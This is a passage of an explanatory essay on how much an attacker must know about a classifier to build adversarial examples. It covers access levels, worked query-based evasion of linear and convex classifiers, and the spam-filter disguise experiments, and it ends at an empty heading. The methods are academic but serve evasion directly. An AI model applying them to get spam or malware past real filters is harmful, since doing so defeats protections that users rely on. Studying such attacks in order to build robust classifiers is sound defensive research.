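# How much an attacker must know about a classifier to construct an adversarial example

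## Classifiers, adversarial examples and what an attacker can know

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts emails into two classes, and a typical image classifier chooses among a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) added a computer-generated noise pattern to a photograph of a tabby cat. The classifier had labelled the original correctly, but it labelled the altered version "shower curtain".

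*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work on spam filters in 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper also stated the attacker's problem formally. Many papers date the field to 2014 instead, which *Wild Patterns* calls a misconception. That year, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could fool deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition.

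The early attacks on deep networks relied on access to the model's internals. Someone who sends photographs to a commercial service sees only its output, which may be a single word. Whether that person can attack the classifier as effectively, and how much they must find out first, depends on what it means to know a classifier.

### Scores, boundaries and budgets

Most classifiers compute a score for each class, such as a probability or a logit (the raw value before conversion to a probability), and label the input with the highest-scoring class. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. On the original cat photograph, "tabby" had a probability of 0.706 and the runner-up, "tiger cat", had 0.221, so the margin was 0.485. On the altered photograph, "shower curtain" had the highest probability, 0.236, and "tabby" had fallen to 0.157. Somewhere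 between the two pictures, the margin reached zero and the label changed. The inputs at which the label changes form the decision boundary, which the attacker tries to cross with a small change to the input.

Calling a perturbation small requires a way to measure it. A classifier's input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the perturbation budget is the largest change to that list that the attacker may make. This change is usually measured in one of three ways. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. If an attacker alters one pixel by 3, another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, the change measures 7 in L1, 5 in L2 and 4 in L-infinity. An L-infinity budget therefore lets an attacker change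 every pixel by up to the full budget, while an L1 budget has to be divided among all the pixels changed.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly. Outside images, they can fail to capture the relevant constraint at all. Malware, for example, must still work after the attacker edits it, and a norm does not measure whether it does.

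An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, a targeted attack only if it returns the particular wrong label that the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are usually harder. With two classes the distinction disappears. (Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for attacks on chosen inputs or users, so the word needs checking from paper to paper.)

### What there is to know

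An attacker may have, lack or half-have each of the following.

- The training data. An attacker might hold the exact examples, similar ones from the same source, or none.
- The input features, meaning the properties to which the system reduces a raw object. For images these are just the pixels. Malware detectors often mix features that anyone can guess, such as a program's system calls, with undisclosed ones, such as its reputation score.
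- The preprocessing between the raw input and the model, such as resizing an image or rounding its values.
- The architecture, that is, the kind of model and how its parts connect, and with it the learning algorithm.
- The weights, the numbers that training sets.
- The scores, for all classes or only for the top few.
- The labels.
- The defence, if there is one. A defence may draw random numbers at test time, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) separates knowing the values drawn from knowing only their distribution.

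Every attacker knows something about the target classifier, so Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge". They point out that anyone who attacks a classifier of animals knows that it learned from pictures of animals, and anyone who attacks an image model knows that its input is pixels. To show what happens without such knowledge, they give the example of a malware detector that analyzes programs as they run. An attacker who doesn't know this might pad the file with code that never executes, which will not change the detector's output.

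An attacker may also know a feature without being able to change it. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, describe an attacker along four dimensions: the features known, the algorithm known, the training instances held, and the features the attacker can modify, which they call "leverage". Features that the attacker cannot modify can cancel out the effect of those it can, so even complete knowledge does not guarantee an adversarial example.

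### Levels of access

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of its taxonomy, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before training). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to send queries. A query is one input sent to the target, together with the answer received. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. For example, one may know the architecture but not the weights, another may have the weights but not the training data, and a third may know the feature representation and have data from the same distribution as the training data.

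The training data matter less for an attack on a finished model than that definition suggests, because the architecture and weights determine the output for every input unless the system adds randomness. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) accordingly count knowledge of both as white-box access to a neural network.

NIST splits black-box attacks by what the target returns. A score-based attack uses the returned scores, while a decision-based attack, also called hard-label or label-only, uses only the predicted label. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, adds a middle case in which the service returns scores for only the few most likely classes. Commercial services commonly work this way, yet the survey found only one attack designed for it. *SoK* also distinguishes attackers who get a single attempt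 and cannot query the target beforehand, such as a malware writer with no access to the victim's scanner. Such an attacker has to build the example on a surrogate, a model that the attacker holds and uses in place of the target, and hope that the example transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Suciu and colleagues found one "black-box" attacker in the literature who knew the full feature representation and another who had only raw data. *Keep It Real* (2025), which concerns defences that compress images before classifying them, uses "black-box" for an attacker who does not know the defence but may use the classifier's gradients (the slopes of its outputs with respect to the input). Most other researchers would call that attacker white-box. A successful black-box attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which items on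 the list above the attacker had.

Defenders, for their part, mostly test against the strongest attacker. The reasoning goes back to Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this to classifiers and adds that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. The usual yardstick is accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after a given attack. It is only as good as the attack, which is why evaluators ask for adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence they face. (Security researchers outside machine learning take that knowledge for granted and reserve "adaptive" for attackers who adjust to earlier responses, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers, points out.)

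### Three depths of characterisation

Access describes what an attacker is given. How much of the classifier the attacker must then work out is a separate question that depends on the attacker's aim.

To fool the classifier once, an attacker needs one direction in which changing one input crosses the decision boundary within the perturbation budget. The change need not be the smallest that works, and the attacker need not know anything about the boundary elsewhere. Sometimes one direction works for many inputs. Co and colleagues found single noise patterns that fooled a model on up to 90% of a dataset.

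Finding the distance from that input to the boundary requires more, because it means finding the smallest change that works and ruling out anything smaller. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point as this distance. The distance matters more to evaluators than to attackers. The paper's method produced changes about five times smaller on average than those from an earlier one-step gradient method, and about ten times smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An attacker who was allowed large changes could have used either method, but an evaluator who relied on the one-step method would have badly overestimated the classifiers' robustness.

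Finally, knowing the whole function means knowing the classifier's output at every possible input. Building a copy of a model, or recovering its weights, from its outputs is called model extraction. Głuch and Urbanke treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale set by the query budget, the largest number of queries the attacker may make. As the budget goes to infinity, the attacker comes to know the function exactly. The interesting cases are those with small budgets, where the attacker knows enough to find a direction and little else.

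### A classifier with two features

For example, a classifier with input features x1 and x2 might use the score s(x) = 2x1 + x2 − 4, labeling an input positive when s is above zero and negative when it is below. With two classes, one number is enough. Here s is the positive class's score minus the negative class's, so for a positive input s is the margin. The boundary is the line 2x1 + x2 = 4. The attacker starts at (3, 1), where s = 3, and wants a negative label.

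Suppose first that the attacker knows the weights, 2 and 1, and the offset, −4, and so needs no queries. For a linear score with weight vector w, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the shortest L2 move to the boundary as −s(x)w/‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Here that sum is 5, so the move is −3 × (2, 1)/5 = (−1.2, −0.6). It ends at (1.8, 0.4) and has length 3/√5, about 1.34. The shortest L1 move lowers only x1, by 1.5, because lowering x1 by one unit reduces the score by 2, while lowering x2 by one unit reduces it by only 1. The shortest L-infinity move lowers both features by 1. Each of these moves ends exactly on the boundary, so the attacker has to go slightly further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the whole change by 2% for this reason.

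If the weights are hidden but the classifier returns s, an attacker can recover the whole function with three queries. Theattacker queries (3, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 2) and receives 3, 5 and 4. Raising x1 by one unit added 2 and raising x2 by one unit added 1, which gives both slopes, and the offset is 3 − 2×3 − 1×1 = −4. The attacker now knows as much as someone who had the weights from the start. Two queries are enough to find one useful direction. The scores at (3, 1) and (2, 1) are 3 and 1, so the score falls by 2 per unit of x1 and reaches zero at x1 = 1.5.

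If the attacker sees only labels, querying (3, 1) returns "positive" but not the distance to the boundary. The attacker holds x2 at 1 and looks for a value of x1 that gives the other label, such as x1 = −1. The boundary must then lie between x1 = −1 and x1 = 3, an interval of length 4. Binary search tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Nine queries shrink the interval to 4/512, or about 0.008, around x1 = 1.5. A second search, with x1 held at 3 and x2 running from 1 down to −3, uses another nine queries to find the boundary near x2 = −2.

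The boundary is 1.5 away along x1 and 3 away along x2, so the first weight must be twice the second. At this precision the estimated ratio is within about 0.02 of the true 2. The attacker cannot learn the scale of the score from labels, since s and 10s give every input the same label. But the attacker does not need the scale, because the two crossing points determine the line, and the line determines the shortest move. Using labels instead of scores raised the number of queries from three to about twenty.

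### Curved boundaries and many dimensions

Both querying attackers knew, independently of their queries, that the score was linear, which is knowledge of the learning algorithm in Biggio and Roli's scheme. Without that knowledge, three scores describe the function only near three points, because a function that bends sharply a little further away could give the same scores. Similarly, binary search finds one place where the label changes along one line, but a curved boundary may cross that line several times and be closest to the input in a different direction.

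When a classifier's boundary is curved, even knowing the weights does not give an attacker the exact distance from an input to the boundary. DeepFool treats the boundary as flat, moves the input to where the flat boundary would lie, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that this may not find the smallest change. The smallest L2 change must meet the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) found that, on neural networks, DeepFool's changes often do not. An attacker with full knowledge of the weights can therefore find a working direction with fairly little computation, but an evaluator with the same knowledge gets only an upper bound on the distance.

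The number of dimensions is probably the larger obstacle for an attacker who has to query. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the method that recovered a linear score with three queries above would need 150,529 for that many features. Guessing directions at random does not help much. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that where the boundary is flat enough, the distance to it in a random direction is about √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of dimensions. That factor is about 1.4 for two features, so almost any guess that points the right way is tolerable, but it rises to about 388 for the image. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) illustrates this with slices through a network's decision boundary near one input. Depending on the directions chosen, the boundary looks sharply curved, nearly flat, or so far off that the input seems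 safe.

The same theorem also shows that an attacker who picks m random directions and finds the best combination of them needs a change only √(d/m) times the shortest. If m is 1% of d, the factor is 10, so an attacker who can make a change ten times the shortest needs to explore only about 1,500 directions for the image instead of 150,000. Where the boundary is flat enough for the linear method to work, this takes about 1,500 score queries.

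## Proofs that partial knowledge can be enough

The attacker in the two-feature example recovered the whole boundary because a straight line takes little information to determine. With hundreds of thousands of features or a curved boundary, reconstruction may take more queries than an attacker can send. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied how much of that work an attacker could skip. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek thought this was unrealistic, and instead assumed a spammer who has a test account behind the filter and can see which messages get through.

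Lowd and Meek's attacker faces a classifier with two classes, positive for malicious inputs and negative for the rest, and learns about it only through membership queries. Each query returns the label of one input and nothing else, so this is a label-only attack. The attacker starts with one positive and one negative example, and also has an ideal input in mind, such as the email that makes the best sales pitch. An adversarial cost function measures how much worse any other input would be for the attacker. Lowd and Meek mostly work with linear costs, which multiply the size of the change in each feature by a weight and add up the results. If all the weights are 1, the cost is the L1 distance from the ideal input. For an email whose features record which words are present, this is the number of words added or removed.

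The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier labels negative. Lowd and Meek call a set of classifiers learnable within a factor k if some procedure always finds a negative input costing at most k times that minimum. The number of queries may grow only polynomially in the number of features and in the number of digits it takes to write down the classifier and the two starting examples. (Their name for the whole problem is adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE.)

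Lowd and Meek's attacker only has to find one low-cost negative input, which is a different task from learning the boundary. In the usual theory of machine learning, a learner succeeds by agreeing with the target on most inputs drawn from some distribution. The attacker's task involves no distribution, and the attacker can be wrong about almost every other input. If all inputs cost the same, the attacker can send the known negative example without making any queries.

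Some classifiers still defeat the attacker. Suppose a classifier has n yes-or-no features and labels every input positive except two. The attacker has one of the two and wants to find the other. Each query rules out only one candidate, and with 30 features there are about a billion. The proofs that partial knowledge can be enough therefore all assume some structure in the classifier.

### Linear classifiers with continuous features

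Lowd and Meek's first algorithm attacks a linear classifier whose features can take any value. The algorithm has three stages, illustrated here with the earlier classifier, whose score is s = 2x1 + x2 − 4. Suppose the attacker's positive example is (3, 1), which is also the ideal input, and the negative example is (0, 0).

The attacker first looks for a feature with a nonzero weight. Starting from the positive example, they change one feature at a time to its value in the negative example until the label flips, which takes at most as many queries as there are features. The inputs just before and just after the flip differ only in one feature, so that feature's weight is nonzero, and the attacker can tell its sign from the labels. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness. Here, the first change, x1 from 3 to 0, flips the label. The label was positive at the larger value of x1, so the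 weight of x1 is positive. The attacker can't learn the scale of the score from labels, so they can set this weight to 1.

The attacker next runs line searches, starting with a binary search along x1 that finds the boundary near x1 = 1.5. The attacker then backs off one unit to (0.5, 1), a known distance on the negative side, and from there moves each of the other features until the label flips. Here x2 has to rise by 2, so x2 has half the weight of x1. In general, a feature that has to move t units has a weight of 1/t. If very large moves in both directions leave the label unchanged, the attacker treats the weight as zero. The prices determine how large a move to try, because a feature with a tiny weight is worth using only if its price is also very low.

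Finally, the attacker goes back to the ideal input and changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost per unit. One feature is enough because the cost per point of score stays the same however far the feature moves, so also changing a feature with a lower ratio would only raise the total cost. With equal unit costs, this is the earlier L1 move, which lowers x1 by 1.5. If a unit of x1 costs 3 and a unit of x2 costs 1, the ratios become 2/3 and 1. The attacker then lowers x2 by 3, at a cost of 3, instead of lowering x1 by 1.5, at a cost of 4.5.

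Lowd and Meek prove that their query attack on linear classifiers can find an adversarial example whose weighted distance from the original input is within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimum. They also prove that the number of queries per feature grows logarithmically with 1/ε and with the ratios between weights. But the attacker still estimates every weight that could matter, and so nearly recovers the classifier.

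### Yes-or-no features

Spam filters mostly use features that record whether a word is present. An attacker can add or remove a word but can't make a partial change, so there is no line to search along. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature has a sign witness, and so whether it can ever affect the label, is NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

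The proof expresses an older problem, subset sum, as a classifier. Subset sum asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. Lowd and Meek make each number the weight of a feature, use the target as the threshold, and add one more feature with a weight between 0 and 1. That last feature can change the label only when some of the other weights add up to exactly the threshold. With weights 3, 5 and 9, this can happen if the threshold is 14, because 5 + 9 = 14, but not if it is 13, because no combination gives 13. Three numbers have only eight combinations, but the count doubles with each number added. The argument does not depend on hiding the weights, so white-box access would not remove the difficulty.

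Yet the attacker can still find a negative input whose cost is at most twice the minimum, provided that every change has the same cost. The attacker starts with the negative example and lists its differences from the ideal input. The attacker then tries to undo each change, and to replace any two changes with a single new one, keeping every edit that leaves the label negative. Each successful edit lowers the cost by one. The attacker stops when no edit works.

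To see why the result costs at most twice the minimum, suppose the ideal message has to lose 10 points of score to pass the filter, and the cheapest disguise does this with two changes. At least one of those two must be worth 5 points or more. Now suppose the attacker has stopped with a disguise of five changes. None of the five is unnecessary, so any four of them fall short of 10 points in total. Split four of them into two pairs, and one pair must be worth less than 5. The attacker could have swapped that pair for the single 5-point change, so they should not have stopped. The same argument works whenever the attacker has more than twice as many changes as necessary. (Changes that the two disguises share drop out of the comparison.)

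The attacker therefore doesn't have to work out whether a word can affect the label of any message. They only test what flipping it does to the current message, and discard the flip if the label turns positive. A discarded word may matter in some other message, and overlooking it may mean the disguise needs more changes, but never more than twice as many as the best disguise. Unlike the attacker with continuous features, this attacker finishes without estimating the weights.

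### Disguising spam

Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of the yes-or-no algorithm on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients, with almost 290,000 features. Both filters were linear. One was a naive Bayes model, which weighs each feature's evidence separately, and the other was a maximum-entropy model, which fits all the weights together. The simulated spammer could use only words from one of three lists: 23,000 English dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 English words picked at random from the filter's features. Each word added or obscured counted as one change. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list, starting each time from one spam message and one legitimate message.

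In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, the attack could not start because the spammer found no sign witness. The spammer searched only the body text of the two messages, and in these runs something outside it determined the label. Lowd and Meek suggest that a spammer could change the subject line or start from a different pair of messages. They excluded the failed runs from the results below.

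| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
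| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median number of changes was within 17% of the minimum in every setting. The worst run made 50% more changes than the minimum, while the theorem allows 100% more. The minimum is apparently the fewest changes possible with the spammer's own word list. Against naive Bayes, for instance, attacks using the list of common words needed about 50% more changes than those using the dictionary, but the ratio to the minimum hardly changed.

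I find the short lists the most telling part for the question of knowledge, or would if the bill were smaller.

An attacker who knew 1,000 of almost 290,000 features, about 0.3%, could disguise a message, and the shorter feature lists cut the median number of queries by about nine-tenths. But 9,000 test emails is still a lot for one disguise, and the worst run took almost 6.5 million. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be simple to analyze and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of email could succeed with far fewer test emails.

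### Classifiers with one convex class

These proofs cover only straight boundaries between two classes. *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, 2012) extends the problem to linear classifiers with more than two classes. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends it to curved boundaries, provided one of the two classes is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. Convex-inducing classifiers include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere and flag everything outside it.

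Suppose first that the positive class is the convex one. The inputs within L1 distance C of the attacker's ideal input form a ball. With two features this is a diamond with four corners, and with D features it has 2D corners. At each corner, a single feature has been changed by the full distance C in one direction. Every other input in the ball is a weighted average of corners. If all the corners are positive, convexity makes everything between them positive too, so the attacker knows that there is no disguise within distance C. If any corner is negative, that corner is a disguise at distance C. The attacker can therefore find out whether the ball contains a disguise by checking only 2D labels, even though it contains infinitely many inputs.

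In the two-feature classifier, the ideal input is (3, 1) and changing either feature by 1 adds 1 to the cost. The corners at cost 1 are (4, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 0), all of which are positive. At cost 2, the corner (1, 1) is negative, so the attacker learns, without estimating either weight, that the minimal cost is between 1 and 2. (It is 1.5.)

Nelson and colleagues use this test in what they call a multi-line search. The known negative example gives an upper bound on the minimal cost, and the attacker also needs a lower bound above zero. Each round tests the corners at the square root of the product of the two bounds, and the result replaces one of the bounds. The attacker can end a round at the first negative corner. They can then drop any direction found positive at that cost, because convexity makes it positive at every lower cost too.

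If R is the initial ratio of the upper bound to the lower one and ε is the tolerance, the number of rounds is

L = ⌈log₂(log₂ R / log₂(1 + ε))⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The search takes at most 2DL queries.

For example, with 1,000 features, a ratio of 1,024 and a tolerance of 10%, L is log₂(log₂ 1,024 / log₂ 1.1) ≈ log₂(10 / 0.1375) ≈ 6.2, rounded up to 7. Each round replaces the ratio with its square root, taking it from 1,024 to 32, 5.7, 2.4, 1.5, 1.24, 1.11 and finally 1.06. With 2,000 corners to check in each round, the attacker needs at most 14,000 queries.

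Nelson and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, since any algorithm needs at least max(D, L) queries, which is 1,000 here. With fewer than D queries, all the positive answers lie in a flat slice of the space, and the boundary could be close or far away in a direction the slice misses. No single input would be near-optimal in both cases. The attacker also needs at least L queries because a classifier can always answer so that a query reduces the ratio to no less than its square root.

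A variant of the search narrows the gap between the bounds when L is large. The attacker follows one direction for about √L steps before checking the others, which reduces the number of queries to the order of L + D√L. This doesn't help in the example, because the variant's proven limit is 14,007 queries. At a tolerance of 5%, L rises to 8, and the variant lowers the limit from 16,000 queries to 14,008.

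When the negative class is the convex one, checking corners no longer works, because the negative region can extend through a face of the ball without reaching a corner. Nelson and colleagues instead have the attacker sample points from the negative region by random walk. The attacker then cuts away a part of the region that cannot contain an input closer to the attacker's original one, and repeats until a sample is close enough or almost nothing is left. With D features, this takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, D⁵ is 10¹⁵, so the method is impractical even though the number of queries is polynomial. The anomaly detector with a spherical boundary is an example of this case, since its normal inputs are the ones inside the sphere.

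The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on how cost is measured. An L1 ball has few corners to check, but under L2 distance, evading a classifier with a convex positive class at near-minimal cost can take exponentially many queries.

### Evading without recovering the boundary

After a multi-line search, the attacker has seen labels only along lines through one input, and many different classifiers would have given the same labels. To recover the boundary, the attacker would have to keep querying until all the remaining candidate classifiers agreed almost everywhere. Evasion requires only one input that every remaining candidate labels negative and whose adversarial cost is close to the minimum under each of them. Nelson and colleagues point out that the candidates may disagree about most of the space.

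Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, show how large the difference can be. They consider an algorithm that can ask whether any chosen point lies in an unknown convex body and draw random points from the body. For some bodies in d dimensions, the algorithm needs at least 2^Ω(√(d/ε)) queries to reproduce the body to within a small error ε, where Ω omits a constant factor. Quadrupling d squares this bound, but only quadruples the limit for multi-line search if L stays the same.

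Goyal and Rademacher's construction starts from an L1 ball, which in n dimensions has 2n corners but 2ⁿ flat faces. They put low pyramids on some of the faces, keeping the whole shape convex. Each query can check only one face for a pyramid. (The full proof combines many such shapes, so that any two bodies in the family barely overlap.) In 20 dimensions, learning the exact shape requires checking about a million faces. An evader who starts at the centre and measures changes by L1 distance has only 40 corners to check and can ignore the pyramids, because they don't move the corners.

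Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, argue that reverse engineering is easy in practice because the defender must have learned the classifier from a manageable number of examples. The attacker can collect similar inputs, get the target's labels for them, and run the same kind of learning algorithm. This is a good argument, but it applies only to classifiers that can be learned efficiently. It also concerns average error over a distribution of inputs, and a low average error doesn't guarantee evasion. Disguised spam may be so rare in ordinary email that a copy could mislabel all of it and still have a tiny average error.

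### What the proofs assume

Both sets of proofs assume that the attacker knows the features and can query any combination of their values. A spammer has to send actual emails, and Nelson and colleagues note that turning a list of feature values back into a legitimate object is generally difficult. In experiments, Lowd and Meek's spammer managed with a partial list of words, but the theorems do not cover that case. The attacker must also know that the classifier is linear or has a convex class. Neural networks need not satisfy either condition, so the evidence that label-only attacks work on them is experimental.

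An attacker can more easily do without the starting information. If it has no negative example, it can test corners at rapidly increasing distances from the ideal input until it finds one, and a similar search inward finds a lower bound. But the proofs limit the number of queries only to polynomial growth, and they assume that nobody reacts to the queries. Nelson and colleagues concede that searching outward from the ideal input makes the attacker's intentions easier to guess.

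Finally, the classifier must stay fixed and answer without noise. One wrong label can send a binary search into the wrong half of its interval or make the attacker discard the best direction, and retraining the classifier can invalidate bounds the attacker has already established. Vorobeychik and Li show that if the defender chooses between two classifiers at random for each input, an attacker's best copy has an error equal to the share of inputs on which the two disagree, multiplied by the probability of the less likely classifier. If they disagree on 10% of inputs and are equally likely to be chosen, the error is 5%. Randomizing protects the defender least when both classifiers are accurate, because they then disagree less often.

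## Proofs that limit what an attacker can learn or use

Nelson and colleagues' search for L1 distance relies on the corners of the L1 ball. An L2 ball has no corners, and they prove that for L2 distance an attacker may need more queries than anyone could send. This holds even when the classifier, as in the L1 case, has a convex positive class, stays fixed and answers every query correctly. Other proofs rely on gaps in what the attacker knows about the training data, on how little each answer reveals, or on the computing power needed to find an adversarial example that certainly exists.

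### Near-minimal changes under L2 distance

Suppose the attacker has found a disguise at distance r from the ideal input, and every query they have tried at a slightly shorter distance has come back positive. With two features, the positive queries are the corners of a polygon inside a circle of radius r. Everything in the polygon is positive because the positive class is convex, but a closer disguise may lie in the gaps between the polygon and the circle. To be sure that r is within 10% of the minimum distance, the attacker needs the polygon to contain a circle of radius r/1.1, or 0.909r. A polygon with seven evenly spaced corners contains a circle of radius 0.901r, and one with eight contains a circle of radius 0.924r, so the attacker needs eight positive queries.

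With many features the gaps become the main problem. A flat cut can slice a thin cap off a round positive region and leave the rest convex. An attacker who has not sent a query inside the cap cannot tell that it is missing, and a high-dimensional sphere has room for an enormous number of such caps. For D features and a tolerance of ε, Nelson and colleagues prove that in the worst case the attacker needs at least

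α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1+ε)² / ((1+ε)² − 1).

With 1,000 features, the formula gives these values:

| Highest cost the attacker accepts | Queries needed in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the minimum | 10³⁷⁹ |
| 2 times the minimum | 10⁶² |
| 10 times the minimum | 151 |
| 32 times the minimum | 2 |

Under L1 distance, 14,000 queries were enough for a tolerance of 10%. The last row fits with another result from Nelson and colleagues. They show that an attacker who searches only along the 2 × D corner directions of the L1 ball can get within a factor of about √D (32 here) of the minimal L2 distance, using a polynomial number of queries. They also prove an exponential bound on queries under L-infinity distance for attackers who want to get within a factor of two of the minimum.

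With more features, the bound stays large even for looser tolerances. For the image with 150,528 numbers, it is still above 10³²⁸ queries for an attacker who accepts ten times the minimum. If the boundary is flat enough, though, about 1,500 score queries achieve the same tolerance. The bound comes from a worst case, an almost perfect ball centred on the attacker's input with one small piece missing, whereas a flat boundary can be reached in a large share of directions. The theorem also applies only to attackers who see just labels. It rules out a single method that works efficiently for every convex class, but a particular classifier may be far easier to attack.

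### Not knowing the training data

Głuch and Urbanke consider an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows how the data are distributed, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm. The attacker lacks only the training examples and any random numbers that the algorithm used. If the algorithm is deterministic, an attacker who had the training examples could repeat the training and would not need to query the classifier.

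Głuch and Urbanke consider an attacker who sends q queries to a classifier, sees the q labels, and then loses access to it. The attacker must then choose a rule for moving every possible input by at most a given L2 distance. They define query complexity as the smallest q with which the attacker can do at least half the damage of a fully informed one, for 99% of the training sets that might have been drawn. For example, if a fully informed attacker could make the classifier wrong on 40% of inputs, the rule must make it wrong on at least 20%.

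Their general bound can be understood by counting. Each answer is one of two labels, so q queries produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Let P be the largest share of the possible classifiers against which any single rule succeeds. Then all the rules together succeed against a share of at most 2^q × P. If the attacker may fail with probability κ, it follows that

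q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

For example, if no rule works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, and the attacker may fail 1% of the time, they need at least log₂(990,000) queries, which rounds up to 20. When P is small, training could have produced many different boundaries that require different attacks. Głuch and Urbanke describe such boundaries as having high entropy. Because of the logarithm, P has to be extremely small for the bound to be large. A bound of 1,000 queries requires a P of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

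A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, can have a P that small. Głuch and Urbanke place two classes on parallel line segments in the plane, each of length m, and train on 2m random points. The boundary between the segments zigzags according to where the nearby training points happened to fall, and one stretch of it reveals almost nothing about a distant one. They prove that the attacker needs on the order of m queries. (The proof is for an attacker who wants a certain fixed share of the full damage. The share depends on the gap between the segments and need not be one-half.)

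If the defender instead fits a straight line to the same data, two binary searches find two points on the line, which determine the whole line. The number of queries then does not depend on m. Głuch and Urbanke argue this informally without proving it. They add that a support vector machine, which picks the line with the widest margin, would run almost exactly midway between the segments. With enough training data, a change of a tenth of the gap would not fool it anywhere, so a well-placed boundary can be safe even if it is easy to learn.

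In their other example, the two classes are concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier is a quadratic network, a small neural network whose hidden units square their inputs, and its boundary is an ellipsoid. In earlier experiments, Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network on a million points in 500 dimensions and estimated its error rate at 10⁻²⁰. Changes of length 0.18 still made it misclassify about half the inputs.

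Głuch and Urbanke prove a bound of order d for a simplified model, not for this network. In the model, all the errors lie in a single cap that points in a random direction and covers 1% of one sphere. Order d queries are necessary and sufficient in that case. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack, because its errors form a more complicated shape. They also expect order d² queries to be enough, because about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid, but they prove neither claim.

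Accuracy can itself provide some protection. If errors are rare, and which inputs they fall on depends unpredictably on the training sample, the attacker has to find them. Głuch and Urbanke prove that this takes at least log(η/(3Cδ)) queries, where δ is the ordinary error rate, η is the error rate under a fully informed attack, and C measures how unevenly the errors are spread. With C = 1, δ = 10⁻²⁰ and η = 1/2, the attacker needs at least 64 queries. This is a very low minimum for such an accurate classifier, although the true number may be much higher.

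A defender can also add the uncertainty deliberately. Głuch and Urbanke describe a procedure that uses random noise and a random division of the input space to turn any accurate classifier into a randomized one, at most doubling its error rate. If the classes are a distance s apart and the attacker can move an input by up to t, the attacker needs on the order of s/(t√d) queries. For the image, √d is 388. Ignoring constant factors, the attacker would need 1,000 queries only if changes were limited to less than 1/388,000 of the distance between the classes. For changes of more realistic size, the result guarantees no meaningful protection, and it does not apply to the randomized defences that researchers have tested.

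These bounds apply to an attacker who must prepare for the whole distribution and can no longer query when the inputs arrive, so none of them protects a single input. Głuch and Urbanke modelled this setting on attacks that train a surrogate, and they note that attacking one given input is a different question. In the nearest-neighbour example, a spammer with one message to disguise would only have to explore the stretch of boundary next to it, and the number of queries needed for that need not grow with m.

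### How much each answer reveals

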